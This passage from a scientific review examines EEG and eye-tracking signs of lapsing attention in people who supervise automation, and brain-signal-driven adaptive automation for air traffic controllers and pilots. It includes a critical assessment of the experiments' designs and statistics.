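Some researchers start from an observable error and examine the brain activity before it, so they don't have to ask participants whether their attention drifted. O'Connell and colleagues had people watch a series of images and pick out those that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. According to *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues, 2026), alpha activity towards the back of the head on the right was already higher up to 20 seconds before a miss. The P3 and a slower wave that reflects anticipation of an event shrank later, up to about four seconds before the miss.

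A study using Mackworth's clock, which Hamann and colleagues review, found a similar sequence. Alpha activity rose about ten seconds before people missed a skip, and the P3 to the hand's ordinary movements fell up to five seconds before the miss. This suggests that attention fades over several seconds rather than only failing at the critical moment. *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity* supports this with a task in which people responded to most signals but had to hold back on a few. The brain's response to an ordinary signal differed depending on whether the person went on to make a mistake on the next one.

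Other methods give much less warning. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* measured how well a program could use brain recordings to recover task-relevant information, such as an item's distance from an object it was approaching. The recordings contained less of this information when people were about to miss an event. The method could identify likely misses about 80 milliseconds after the item appeared, more than a second before people would normally have responded. It also worked for people whose data had not been used to set the threshold, which is useful because a system that does not need fitting to each person would be easier to install.

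Alpha activity means different things in different circumstances. *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* found more of it when drivers said their minds had wandered. But it also cites an experiment in which people counted their breaths and reported when they noticed their minds wandering. Their alpha activity was lower just before they reported it. *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance* found that in rested people, bursts of alpha activity indicated higher vigilance. After a long time awake, people were more likely to have their eyes closed in the two seconds before a lapse, probably because they were briefly falling asleep.

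These studies also analyze the seconds before known misses. A warning system has to predict misses, so it matters how often alpha activity rises without a miss following. An average rise 20 seconds before errors does not mean that a supervisor who shows such a rise will make an error 20 seconds later.

Patterns in response times can also precede errors and reports of mind wandering. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) reviews experiments in which a computer detected these patterns and responded immediately. This works in tasks that require a response every second or so, but someone supervising a reliable autopilot may not press anything for an hour, so there would be no response times to measure.

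A flickering display could provide a continuous signal without requiring a response. In another experiment with Mackworth's clock, which lasted 45 minutes, researchers added a dim flicker at 14 cycles a second. The brain's steady-state response to the flicker weakened before lapses, whereas the response to ONERA's pulsing noise did not. This may be partly because the flicker was visual, like the task, while the noise was unrelated to the drone. Hamann and colleagues suggest flickering several cockpit instruments at different rates to identify which ones a pilot is attending to, including any the pilot is not looking at directly. No such monitor is in operational use, and many signs linked to fading attention also appear when a pilot is stressed or overloaded.

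## How the brain responds when a machine makes an error

A supervisor's job is to notice when a machine makes an error. The brain's response to those errors might therefore reveal more about supervision than a general signal such as alpha activity, which rises when thoughts drift but also when people close their eyes. Psychologists call the checking of actions and their results performance monitoring, and most of what they know about it comes from people making their own mistakes.

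### After one's own mistake

In 1966 the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt found that people who pressed the wrong button in a fast choice task could correct themselves without any signal that they had made a mistake. Later researchers recorded EEG during such tasks. A common one is the flanker task, in which a person reports which way the middle arrowhead in a row points. The arrowheads on either side sometimes point the other way, which leads to errors.

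*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review by Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), describes two ERP waves evoked by a wrong button press. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a negative wave over the front and middle of the head that peaks about 80 milliseconds after the press. It is larger when experimenters ask for accuracy rather than speed. Correct presses are also followed by a negative wave, but a smaller one. The error positivity (Pe) is a positive wave further back on the head, roughly 350 to 500 milliseconds after the press. Some researchers regard it as a P3 evoked by the error.

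The ERN and the Pe seem to reflect different processes. Muscle recordings show that people sometimes start the wrong response but stop before pressing the button. The ERN follows both these partial errors and completed ones, whereas the Pe follows only completed ones. Most researchers link the Pe to awareness of the error. A conference abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* describes errors that evoked a Pe but no ERN, and concludes that two independent systems produce the waves. The Pe is probably more useful for studying supervisors, who must know the machine has made an error before they can step in.

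The ERN corresponds to a burst of theta activity, and most studies trace it to the posterior medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Theta activity also rises when people learn that a result was worse than they expected. About 250 milliseconds after this feedback, a wave similar to the ERN appears, called the feedback-related negativity (FRN).

Researchers disagree about what sets off these waves. According to reinforcement-learning theory, the brain produces them when an outcome is worse than expected and uses the signal to learn. A newer theory holds that any unexpected outcome sets them off, whether good or bad. If surprise alone drives the response, a supervisor who trusts a machine completely should respond more strongly to its error than a sceptical supervisor would, as long as they notice it.

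### After someone else's mistake

People who watch someone else make a mistake produce similar waves, but later and weaker. The early negative wave usually peaks about 230 to 250 milliseconds after the observed error, and the positive wave follows between 250 and 500 milliseconds. Some delay is expected because observers have to see and interpret what happened.

De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, measured how the brains of 19 people responded to their own errors and to a computer's errors. The participants alternated between doing a flanker task and watching computer algorithms do it.

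| Difference between errors and correct choices | Own errors | Algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Early negative wave | 10.1 microvolts | 2.0 microvolts |
| Later positive wave | 9.2 microvolts | 4.2 microvolts |

Largely the same brain regions seem to respond to a person's own errors and to a machine's. Zubarev (2018) compared responses to people's own errors, to negative feedback and to mistakes by a brain-computer interface, a system that turns brain signals into commands. The responses came from largely overlapping sources in the medial frontal and medial parietal cortex.

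Somon and colleagues point out in their review that people using a brain-computer interface make or imagine a movement, and that most of the other experiments showed participants a person or a human-like figure moving. A supervisor may not make, imagine or watch any such movement, yet two leading theories of the ERN assume that the brain has a motor command to check. However, the review also cites a gambling experiment in which people who passively watched computer-generated wins and losses still produced an FRN, so movement does not seem to be essential.

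Several studies of machine errors found another negative wave, 400 to 550 milliseconds after the error. It resembles the wave seen after a word that makes no sense in its sentence, and may mean that the observer has registered the machine's action as out of place.

### A possible sign of being out of the loop

Somon and colleagues proposed using research on performance monitoring to study people who supervise machines. Poor checking of the machine is central to the out-of-the-loop problem. If the brain's response to errors reflects that checking, a weaker response to a machine's errors could indicate that a supervisor is out of the loop.

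Somon and colleagues' most direct evidence was an experiment by Kam and colleagues in which people estimated intervals of time and received feedback. The feedback-related negativity (FRN) was smaller when their minds had wandered. The experiment shows that drifting attention can weaken this kind of response, but the participants were judging their own performance and had no automation to supervise. Somon and colleagues were therefore generous in calling it the first demonstrated relationship between the out-of-the-loop phenomenon and performance monitoring.

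Somon and colleagues also suggested why machines might evoke weaker responses than people do. Observers feel less empathy for a machine, and one study found that operators trusted an automated system to allocate tasks more than they trusted a human colleague. People also tend to feel less agency when working with a machine, and studies have linked reduced agency to a smaller FRN and P3 after bad outcomes. This seems to conflict with the experiments described earlier, in which the P3 was smaller after effects that people felt they had caused. One possible explanation is that people care more about a bad outcome when they are responsible for it, which could outweigh the weakening effect of prediction.

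### Human and machine errors in a simple task

In *Human or not human?* (2019), Somon and colleagues had participants supervise either a person or an automated system doing a flanker task with vertically arranged arrowheads. The researchers also varied the task's difficulty.

Errors by the person and by the machine both evoked a large N2 (a negative wave that can follow an unexpected event), followed by a P3. This similarity is good evidence that people monitor a machine's actions much as they monitor another person's, at least when they are only watching. The P3 was smaller for the machine's errors. Somon and colleagues noted that this fitted behavioural studies of how people treat machines, but they had not clearly anticipated it and called for other experiments to replicate it.

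A smaller P3 could mean that people pay less attention to a machine because they trust it. It could also mean that they find another person's mistakes more interesting, which would have little to do with complacency. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary people's trust in the machine while keeping the machine the same.

The brain's response to both human and machine errors was also weaker when the task was hard. People are probably less certain that they have seen an error when the display is difficult to read. A poor display may therefore weaken the response even in a supervisor who is paying full attention. Competing work can also reduce the P3, as it did in people driving by hand.

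Later studies also found different responses to people and machines, but the direction of the difference varied. *To err is human* (Neszmélyi and Pfister, 2025) reported that performance-monitoring ERPs differed between interactions with human partners and with machines. Pfister, Weller and Kunde (2020) had concluded from behavioural research that people may use performance monitoring especially to deal with the variability of social interaction. Since machines usually behave more predictably than people, this would explain a weaker response to machines without reference to trust. But in an exploratory experiment on coordinating with a partner, responses over the front and middle of the head were stronger when the partner was a robot.

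The brain's response to a machine's error may also depend on the person's goal. Musco (2025) cites behavioural evidence that people's understanding of an interaction's goal affects how relevant they find their partner's errors. A supervisor usually wants the machine to succeed, so experiments in which people have no stake in the outcome may not accurately reflect how supervisors respond to its errors.

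### A flight simulator with frequent errors

*Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) used a more realistic task, run on the ONERA simulator from the mind-wandering experiments. An aircraft flew towards an obstacle, with five more obstacles off to the sides, and the simulator announced whether the aircraft would turn left or right. A turn towards the other obstacles was an error. In easy blocks these obstacles formed a column on one side, and in difficult blocks they were scattered.

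The simulation froze as soon as the simulator announced its choice. After one second, a circle around the aircraft turned green, and the participant clicked to report whether the choice was correct. The delay separated brain activity related to the click from the brain's response to the announcement. The aircraft then made the turn, and a message showed whether it had avoided all the obstacles.

Twenty people took part in two sessions on separate days, and the researchers analysed data from 18 of these people. Each person judged 300 choices, 40 per cent of which were wrong. They judged 97.6 per cent of the choices correctly, with no detectable difference between easy and difficult blocks or between the beginning and end of the sessions.

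| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors evoke a larger early negative wave than correct choices | Not in the main analysis, though a follow-up test found a difference of 0.7 microvolts |
| Errors evoke a larger late positive wave | The opposite: a smaller wave, from about 530 to 610 milliseconds |
| Errors bring more theta activity | Confirmed, from about 160 to 450 milliseconds |
| Difficulty reduces the late positive wave | No reliable effect |
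| The evoked response shrinks over the session | No reliable change |
| Alpha activity rises over the session | The opposite in the first half-second; later, a rise after correct choices only |

Two results were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. First, they had expected the late positive wave to be larger after errors, as in simpler tasks, but it was larger after correct choices. They later suggested that this larger wave resembles the "reward positivity", a response to good outcomes that researchers usually observe when money is at stake. This is possible, but participants won nothing when the aircraft turned the right way.

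Variable timing could also have produced the smaller wave. Participants may have had to look at the obstacles again to recognise an error, which would take a different amount of time on each occasion. Each error could then evoke a full-sized wave, but at a different moment, so averaging the responses would flatten the wave.

Theta activity is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers calculated its strength, or power, in each trial before averaging. Suppose that at one moment the theta wave is at +5 microvolts in one trial and −5 in another. The average voltage is zero, but power depends on the square of the voltage, so both trials contribute 25 and the average is also 25. An error can therefore increase theta power without producing a larger ERP. Theta's timing did vary from trial to trial in this experiment, and Somon and colleagues concluded that such analyses are more informative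 than ERPs in changing, realistic tasks.

The theta prediction was the most clearly confirmed, but the result does not perfectly match earlier research. The difference in theta appeared at 38 electrodes across the head, though apparently not at the two midline electrodes where theta linked to error monitoring is usually strongest. Somon and colleagues acknowledged that the connection between their result and error-monitoring theta remained unclear.

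The second failed prediction concerned alpha, which many studies have found rises as people tire. These participants did tire, as their average sleepiness rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale, and their average boredom also rose, from 4.1 to 6.3 out of 10. But alpha in the half-second after the announcement was lower at the end of the sessions than at the beginning. Alpha after correct choices was higher at the end, but only from about 460 to 750 milliseconds.

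The method may explain some of this. The researchers expressed alpha as a change from a baseline, in decibels. If alpha was higher throughout by the end of a session, the baseline would have been higher too. For example, a rise from 10 units to 15 early in the session is

10 × log₁₀(15 ÷ 10) = 1.8 decibels

while a rise from 15 units to 18 later is only 0.8 decibels. The measure would have fallen even though there was more alpha activity both before and after the announcement. The result therefore does not show that these people had less alpha activity when they were tired.

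### Did monitoring get worse?

Theta activity after the announcement also fell from the beginning to the end of the sessions. When the researchers analyzed errors and correct choices separately, the fall was statistically significant only for errors. They described this decline as degraded monitoring that could become a biomarker of an inability to supervise properly.

The participants' performance does not support that interpretation, because they continued to judge almost every choice correctly as their theta response weakened. Somon and colleagues acknowledged that the weakening might reflect habituation. Someone who has judged a hundred similar displays may need less effort to spot an error, and theta often rises with mental effort. A weaker response would then mean that the supervisor had become more efficient.

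The timing also raises doubts, because the overall fall in theta began when the announcement appeared, too early to be a response to its content. This kind of analysis blurs timing, so some of the later difference may appear earlier than it occurred. Part of the change could also be a weaker reaction to the "CONFLICT AHEAD" warning shown 200 milliseconds before the announcement.

The experiment could not compare detected errors with missed ones, which would be the most direct way to connect the brain response to failed supervision. Participants misjudged only about 7 of their 300 choices on average, and the researchers excluded those trials from the EEG analysis, so it covered only successful supervision.

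### Why frequent errors don't make people complacent

Researchers needed many errors because EEG averages from a few trials are too noisy. Trials lasted about 30 seconds, so at an error rate of 40 per cent, each person encountered 120 errors in about two and a half hours. At 1 per cent, the same number of errors would have taken 12,000 trials, or about 100 hours.

But complacency depends on errors being rare enough for people to stop expecting them, and these participants encountered one about every 75 seconds. In the earlier drone experiment by Gouraud and colleagues, people trusted the autopilot less, and so had more reason to supervise it, when it was wrong 40 per cent of the time than when it was seldom wrong.

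The procedure also prevented people from neglecting their job. Unlike a real autopilot, the simulation stopped after every choice until they had judged whether it was correct. Someone who had stopped paying attention would have noticed the pause, looked at the obstacles and answered correctly.

Somon and colleagues acknowledged the high error rate and the freezing as limitations. In defence of the error rate, they cited a virtual-reality study by Pezzetta and colleagues in which a human-like figure made errors 70 per cent of the time and its errors still evoked distinctive brain responses. This is a good reply to the concern that the brain might stop responding to frequent errors, but it does not address the objection about complacency, because participants can respond to every error without ever trusting the machine enough to stop checking it.

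The experiment therefore shows how an attentive supervisor's brain responds to an error, which researchers would need to know to recognise a weakened response. But no condition in the experiment was likely to put people out of the loop, so the results neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis.

### Trust can make the response larger

De Visser and colleagues had participants watch four algorithms do the flanker task, with a small light indicating each choice. The researchers told them, as a cover story, that top programmers had written two of the algorithms and poor programmers the other two. In each pair, one algorithm was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. To keep participants attentive, the researchers asked them every 8 to 24 trials whether the last choice had been correct.

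The researchers expected the strongest response to errors by a supposed expert algorithm that was usually right, and the weakest to errors by a supposed novice that was often wrong. The expert and novice labels influenced trust at first but ultimately did not matter, because people learned how good each algorithm was after watching it once. Reliability had no detectable effect on the early negative wave but a large effect on the positive one.

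| Algorithm | After an error | After a correct choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 6.3 microvolts | 0.2 microvolts | 6.1 microvolts |
| 60% reliable | 3.6 microvolts | 1.2 microvolts | 2.4 microvolts |

People also had a larger positive wave after errors by algorithms they trusted more. The reliable algorithm's errors surprised participants because they were uncommon. Trust may make an error more surprising to people who see it, but also make people less likely to look. The experiment deliberately kept participants watching closely, so it measured only the first effect. Its result therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that a trusting supervisor will respond weakly to errors.

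This is a serious problem for using the response as an alarm. A weak response could come from a complacent supervisor who is hardly watching or from a suspicious one who is watching closely and expected the error, and the two would need opposite kinds of help.

The link between trust and the positive wave may also reflect how rare the errors were. The more trusted algorithms were mostly those that made fewer errors, and rare events tend to evoke a larger P3 whether or not trust is involved. The statistical model behind the link accounted for how many times people had watched the algorithms, but not for how often each one was wrong. To separate trust from rarity, researchers would need algorithms that make equally many errors but that people trust to different degrees. The cover stories could have produced these differences in trust if people had continued to believe them. De Visser and colleagues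 suggest that people might believe such stories for longer in a harder task, where they cannot easily judge the algorithm's reliability for themselves.

The brain's response to a machine's error does not seem to depend on whether the person is cooperating or competing with the machine. In *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams*, Perez-Osorio, Steindel and colleagues had people either collect points together with an algorithm or compete against it. The ERPs showed that people in both groups tracked the algorithm's errors. Competitors were faster and made fewer errors when doing the task themselves, so the social setting did change their own performance.

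### Disagreement with a simulated AI

In a flanker task, people can see immediately when a machine is wrong, but supervisors often have to judge a machine when they are unsure of the right answer themselves. Roeder describes an experiment on this situation in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*. Thirty-four people judged whether photographs of faces were real or computer-generated, 560 times each. After each judgement, they saw what they believed was an AI system's judgement of the same face. It actually came from a program set to agree with the participant in 75 per cent of trials and disagree in the rest.

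Disagreement evoked a larger N2 and then a larger P3 than agreement did. The late part of the P3, the P3b, peaked 700 milliseconds after the AI's answer appeared. It was about 3.1 microvolts larger after disagreement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 4.9. The sequence resembles the response to observed errors but came somewhat later.

The three reviewers whose comments eLife published with the paper doubted that the experiment measured trust in AI. Participants were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and the AI's answers depended on theirs. A disagreement therefore gave them no evidence of whether they or the AI was wrong. One reviewer objected that the participants and the AI did not really cooperate, because the AI's answer did not affect the participant's decision. Another pointed out that the AI's advice was only a figure turning green or blue,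 which participants may not have seen as advice. The experiment also had no comparison without an AI, so any uncertain feedback might have produced the same response.

Roeder replied that participants believed the AI was making independent judgements, and that interviews after the experiment indicated that they had taken the task seriously. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that they pressed buttons at random, but it does not address the missing comparison. The researchers compared their task to an "oddball" experiment, in which people respond more strongly to an uncommon event in a series of common ones. Disagreement was a third as common as agreement, so its rarity could account for much of the result.

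The same explanation fits a pattern across the experiments, in which the late positive wave increased less when errors or disagreements were more common. The wave was 6.1 microvolts larger after errors that made up 10 per cent of an algorithm's choices, 3.1 larger after disagreements that made up 25 per cent, and 2.4 larger after errors that made up 40 per cent. In the flight simulator, also with 40 per cent errors, it was smaller after errors than after correct choices. The tasks and measurements differed too much for a strict comparison, but researchers who want to use this wave to measure supervision will have to control for how often the machine is wrong.

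Roeder also asked participants to rate the AI's reliability after each block of trials. Changes in these ratings were related to brain activity before the AI's answer appeared, while people were still making their own decisions, so that activity cannot have been a response to what the AI did in that trial. It may have reflected how confident people were in their own judgements, which they then used to rate the AI. If so, a signal that varies with trust in a machine may partly measure the supervisor's confidence in their own judgement.

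### How to test the hypothesis

The closest experiment so far belongs to a French project. ANR's *Characterization of cerebral and oculometric markers of the out-of-the-loop phenomenon* aims to find signs of the OOL state in EEG and eye movements, and lists producing that state in the laboratory among the scientific challenges. Salomone (2026), in *How emotional context and trust shape cognitive processes*, reports early results from 15 of the 28 participants in an experiment with a drone that the researchers designed never to make an error, so that participants would trust it highly. In one 90-minute session, participants stated which way they would turn before the drone announced its choice, and in the other they only watched.

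When the drone announced its choice, people who were only watching looked at it less than those who had stated a direction, and had a smaller negative wave and less theta activity over the front and middle of the head. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for a disengaged supervisor. But people who had stated a direction could compare it with the drone's choice, which may increase theta regardless of engagement. Because the experiment included no errors, it also could not establish whether people with weaker responses would have missed one.

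A direct test would have to make some people complacent while keeping the number of errors the same for everyone. Parasuraman's 1993 experiment offers a way to do this. People missed far more malfunctions when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, although both conditions had an average of 4.5 malfunctions for them to catch in each ten-minute block. Ten such blocks would produce about 45 malfunctions per person, close to the average of 43 usable errors that de Visser and colleagues obtained for each of their reliable algorithms.

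The experiment would also need an eye tracker, because someone who never looks at a faulty gauge will have no response to the fault. Researchers could align the EEG to each person's first look at the gauge after it fails. The hypothesis predicts a weaker response in the complacent group even then. If the response were equally strong in both groups, the problem would be where people look, which a camera could detect without electrodes. If surprise has the larger effect, the complacent group's response should be stronger.

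Complacent people would look at fewer of the faults, which would make their averages noisier. If background brain activity varies by 10 microvolts from trial to trial, averaging over 45 failures reduces that variation to about 1.5 microvolts, but averaging over 15 reduces it only to 2.6. The experiment would therefore need considerably more people than the 15 to 20 who usually take part in these studies. It would also have to test whether a person's weak response to one failure predicts that they will miss the next, because a difference between groups would not be enough to predict an individual's lapses.

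A supervisor of real automation may go months without seeing an error, so a device that relied on brain responses to errors would warn too late. Salomone measured responses to the machine's correct actions, which a device could record throughout a shift. Researchers would still have to show that a weak response to correct actions predicts a missed error later.

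## Automation that adjusts to air traffic controllers' brain signals

Brain rhythms such as alpha and theta continue whether or not a machine makes an error, so a device could record them throughout a shift. Adaptive automation can use this recording to transfer tasks to the supervisor or take them back. Designers can also tie these transfers to events, such as a surge in traffic, or to the supervisor's performance. But performance is a poor trigger because most of the time supervisors do nothing that a machine could score.

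Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested the Vigilance and Attention Controller (VAC), a system that gives air traffic controllers more manual work when their EEG indicates low vigilance. The researchers designed it for a future in which software directs most aircraft and controllers mainly watch.

### From brain rhythms to a vigilance score

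Controllers wore 15 electrodes, mostly over the front of the head and further back towards the crown. Software cut the EEG into overlapping two-second pieces, corrected for blinks, discarded pieces in which the voltage was implausibly large or changed implausibly fast, and calculated the strength of each rhythm. The frequency of alpha varies between people, so the researchers first located each controller's alpha peak from a one-minute recording with eyes closed. For someone with a peak at 10 cycles a second, the software counted 4 to 8 as theta, 8 to 12 as alpha and 12 to 26 as beta.

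The system then needed examples of high and low vigilance from each person. Controllers supervised highly automated traffic for 15 minutes, and the researchers asked them two questions about it during the first five. The researchers assumed that vigilance was high in those five minutes and low in the last five. A machine-learning program selected the rhythms and electrodes that best separated the two periods and combined them into a score:

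score = (weight 1 × power 1) + (weight 2 × power 2) + … + constant

The program set the weights so that the score was close to 1 in the first period and close to 0 in the last. During the experiment, the system averaged the score over 30 seconds to smooth it. The threshold between high and low vigilance also came from each person's calibration, and Di Flumeri and colleagues do not report its numerical value.

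Every five minutes, the system switched the automation to its lower level if the score had been mainly low, or returned it to the higher level if the score had been mainly high.

| Part of the job | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an aircraft into the sector | Automatic | By hand |
| Conflict predicted within 60 seconds | Software resolves it | Software highlights the aircraft, controller must act |
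| Aircraft off course, too close together or off schedule | Software resolves it | Software highlights the aircraft, controller must act |
| Aircraft the controller has not looked at recently | No highlight | Highlight |
| Display of spacing between landing aircraft | Hidden | Visible |
| Size of the sector | Standard | Larger |
| On-screen questions about the traffic | None | Some |

An eye tracker triggered the highlight for neglected aircraft. The highlight came on when the controller had not looked at an aircraft for as long as the aircraft took to fly 1.5 nautical miles, which is about 25 seconds at 220 knots. Eye movements did not contribute to the vigilance score.

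### Results with the system on and off

Fourteen professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service, all men, supervised simulated traffic based on Munich airport. Each did one 45-minute session with the automation fixed at the high level and another with the VAC on, in random order. About 100 aircraft appeared in each session.

The average vigilance score was 0.42 with the VAC off and 0.51 with it on. Controllers' scores were below the threshold 60 per cent of the time with it off and 39 per cent with it on. Between the first and last five minutes, the score fell by 50 per cent without the VAC and by 21 per cent with it, but the researchers did not test this last difference statistically.

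The eye-tracking results were less clear. Controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner with the VAC on, but the difference was barely statistically significant. They also made fewer fixations, 4.3 per second instead of 4.6. Di Flumeri and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign of more careful looking, but acknowledged that more fixations could equally mean more active monitoring. They could not check by comparing fixation lengths, because the database recorded times only to the nearest second.

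Questionnaires found no significant difference in workload or mind wandering. The researchers also could not measure how well the controllers did their job, because under full automation the job required almost no actions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the VAC helped anyone catch a failure.

### Was it the brain signal or the extra work?

With the VAC on, controllers had more to do, received more help in directing their attention and answered questions about the traffic. Any of these changes might have kept them alert, regardless of when they were introduced. A fairer comparison would give another group the same changes at times unrelated to their EEG. Di Flumeri and colleagues recognised this and left a test with random timing to future research.

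Extra work can change a person's EEG even when brain signals don't trigger that work. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* reports an experiment in which 24 cadet pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320. Switching off the automatic control of engine power increased EEG signs of awareness and concentration.

The vigilance score also both triggered changes in automation and served as the main measure of success. The program was trained only on data from people watching highly automated traffic, so it had no examples of anyone working at the lower level of automation. Clicking on aircraft and searching a larger sector involve different eye and hand movements, which could raise the score even if the controller was no more vigilant. The calibration also compared the beginning of a 15-minute period with the end, so boredom, sleepiness and slowly changing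 contact between the electrodes and the skin could all have helped to distinguish the two.

The results are good evidence that the lower level of automation kept controllers' EEG closer to its state at the start of a session, but much weaker evidence that reading the EEG was necessary for this. Four of the researchers also worked for BrainSigns, a company in Rome, and had patented the classification method, which makes an independent test with proper controls more important.

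### NASA's engagement index

NASA researchers had run a comparison of this kind almost two decades earlier. Their system used a simpler score, which Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, selected from several candidates:

engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta tends to rise with alertness, while alpha and theta tend to rise as it falls, so the ratio should be high in an engaged person. Later studies multiplied it by 20. Suppose a person's baseline has 5 units of beta, 6 of alpha and 4 of theta. The index is

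20 × 5 ÷ (6 + 4) = 10

If beta then falls to 4.8 while alpha rises to 7.2 and theta to 4.8, the index becomes

20 × 4.8 ÷ (7.2 + 4.8) = 8

The index is now below the baseline, so the system makes the person do a task by hand. When the index rises above 10, the system automates the task again. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, and it should produce frequent switches around the baseline. Positive feedback instead automates the task when engagement falls, which should lower engagement further and produce longer, less regular episodes.

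Pope and colleagues used this contrast to judge the candidate indices. An index that responds to the task should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback, and the ratio above fitted this pattern best. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, reports that they had tested only six people. Freeman repeated the test with 36 and again found that the same ratio worked best.

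Freeman also measured how accurately people kept a moving target centred with a joystick when they had control. Their error was 8 per cent lower under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Positive feedback might have made people worse, so this comparison does not show that negative feedback helped. The difference did not depend reliably on which index drove the switching, but with performance data from only six people per index, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

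Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, separated the effect of the switches' timing from that of their number. Twelve students did the tracking task while their EEG switched it between manual and automatic. Another twelve were each "yoked" to a partner in the first group and received exactly the same sequence of switches, regardless of their own EEG. The remaining twelve received a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone also counted occasional high tones among low ones.

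| Group | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own EEG | 8.6 | 64 |
| Yoked to a partner | 11.1 | 88 |
| Random timing | 10.5 | 89 |

These figures combine trials with both kinds of feedback. Tracking was most accurate when a person's own EEG controlled the switching under negative feedback. In those trials, the P3 to the high tones was also about twice as large as in the yoked group (4.4 versus 2.2 microvolts), which suggests that people had more attention to spare.

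This is the best evidence that the timing of the switches matters. The yoked group did the same amount of manual work, so extra work cannot explain the difference. But the overall difference in tracking between the groups only just reached statistical significance. Under negative feedback, the task also switched between the person and the automation about every 14 seconds, which is very different from supervising an autopilot for hours. The researchers also measured how well people steered rather than whether they noticed failures.

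Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used a task closer to supervision. They added gauges like those in Parasuraman's complacency experiment, with an automatic monitor that sometimes missed a malfunction. People whose own EEG switched the tracking task caught 87 per cent of the malfunctions the monitor missed, compared with 77 per cent in a yoked group. Scores varied so much within the groups that this difference could easily be due to chance. Tracking, fuel management and workload did not differ reliably either.

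Awareness of the displays did depend on the system for people whose questionnaire answers indicated a tendency towards complacency. In the yoked group, they remembered fewer of the readings than others did, but this gap largely disappeared with EEG-driven switching. Bailey and colleagues had expected these people to benefit most, but this was an isolated result among many comparisons, and only 36 people contributed data.

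In their second experiment, people could automate the tracking task for ten seconds at a time by pressing a key. They managed the fuel less well and reported a higher workload than partners whose tracking task was automated at the same times without their choosing. Deciding when to ask for help is itself a task, which is a reasonable argument for a system that decides automatically. A fixed schedule would also remove that decision, and it needs no electrodes. Prinzel and colleagues cite evidence that temporarily returning a monitoring task to manual control reduces missed failures afterwards, so a brain-driven system has to do better than a timer to justify the extra equipment.

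### A detector with 99 per cent accuracy

The VAC and the engagement index both combine a few rhythms in a simple formula. *Keeping pilots in the loop* (Yiu, Ng and colleagues, 2025) instead used deep learning, in which a program with many layers learns for itself which patterns matter. The data came from 24 cadet pilots, who each flew an A320 simulator from Hong Kong towards Fukuoka three times, cruising for about an hour each time. One flight was fully automated, one had manual control of engine power, and one was entirely manual.

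The researchers turned each two-second segment of EEG into coloured maps of the scalp, one for each of five rhythms. Their program first classified the maps by which of the three flights they came from. For maps from the fully automated flight, it then classified the pilot as in or out of the loop. It was right 99.2 per cent of the time at the first stage and 99.1 per cent at the second.

The labels for the second stage came from reaction times. Occasionally a tablet turned red and played a trumpet call until the pilot touched it. A statistical procedure divided the reaction times from the automated flight into a faster and a slower group, and the researchers labelled the slower group "out of the loop". The procedure was set to find two groups, so it would have found a slower one even if every pilot had been attentive. A pilot can also react to the tablet without knowing what the aircraft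 is doing.

The study's own results cast further doubt on the labels. Pilots reacted about as slowly when flying entirely by hand as when the flight was fully automated, and fastest when they controlled only engine power. They were presumably slow when flying by hand because they were busy, so a slow reaction can come from a pilot who is fully in the loop.

Yiu and colleagues tested the program on a random 10 per cent of the data from each pilot's flights and used the rest to develop it, so they did not test it on new people. Brain activity changes little from one moment to the next, and with random selection about 99 in 100 test pieces would have at least one immediate neighbour in the development data. The program could therefore do well by recognising a familiar stretch of recording.

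Another problem with the first stage is that each pilot made only one flight of each type. If the headset sat slightly differently on the second flight, it would leave a pattern throughout that recording, and the program could identify the flight from that pattern rather than from the pilot's state of mind.

Yiu and colleagues also examined which features influenced the program in a few randomly chosen examples. Strong slow rhythms and weak beta and gamma rhythms, which are the fastest, counted towards "out of the loop". The researchers saw this as a reason to trust the program, since the pattern matches what scientists know about drowsiness. The match makes it less likely that the program relied only on quirks of the recording. But it also suggests that the program detects drowsiness, which is different from being out of the loop, since either can occur without the other. The researchers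 proposed using the program to adjust the autopilot but did not test it in that role.

Models are usually less accurate when tested on new people. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, 20 of which developed models to classify or predict states such as vigilance, fatigue and workload. Several models tested on the same people they were trained on exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. One EEG model of declining vigilance, tested each time on two people whose data had not been used to train it, reached 64 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but accuracy in the sixties is a more realistic expectation for a controller whose data was not used in training.

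### People differ, and they move

Calibrating the system to each person avoids some of this loss. NASA's system compared people with their own baseline, and the VAC fitted its whole formula to each controller. Such calibration is impractical in a control room, where Aich and colleagues expect any set-up longer than a few minutes to disrupt operations. The VAC needed an electrode cap and 15 minutes of deliberately dull work. Its designers calibrated it just before the experiment, so they did not test whether the formula would still work the next day.

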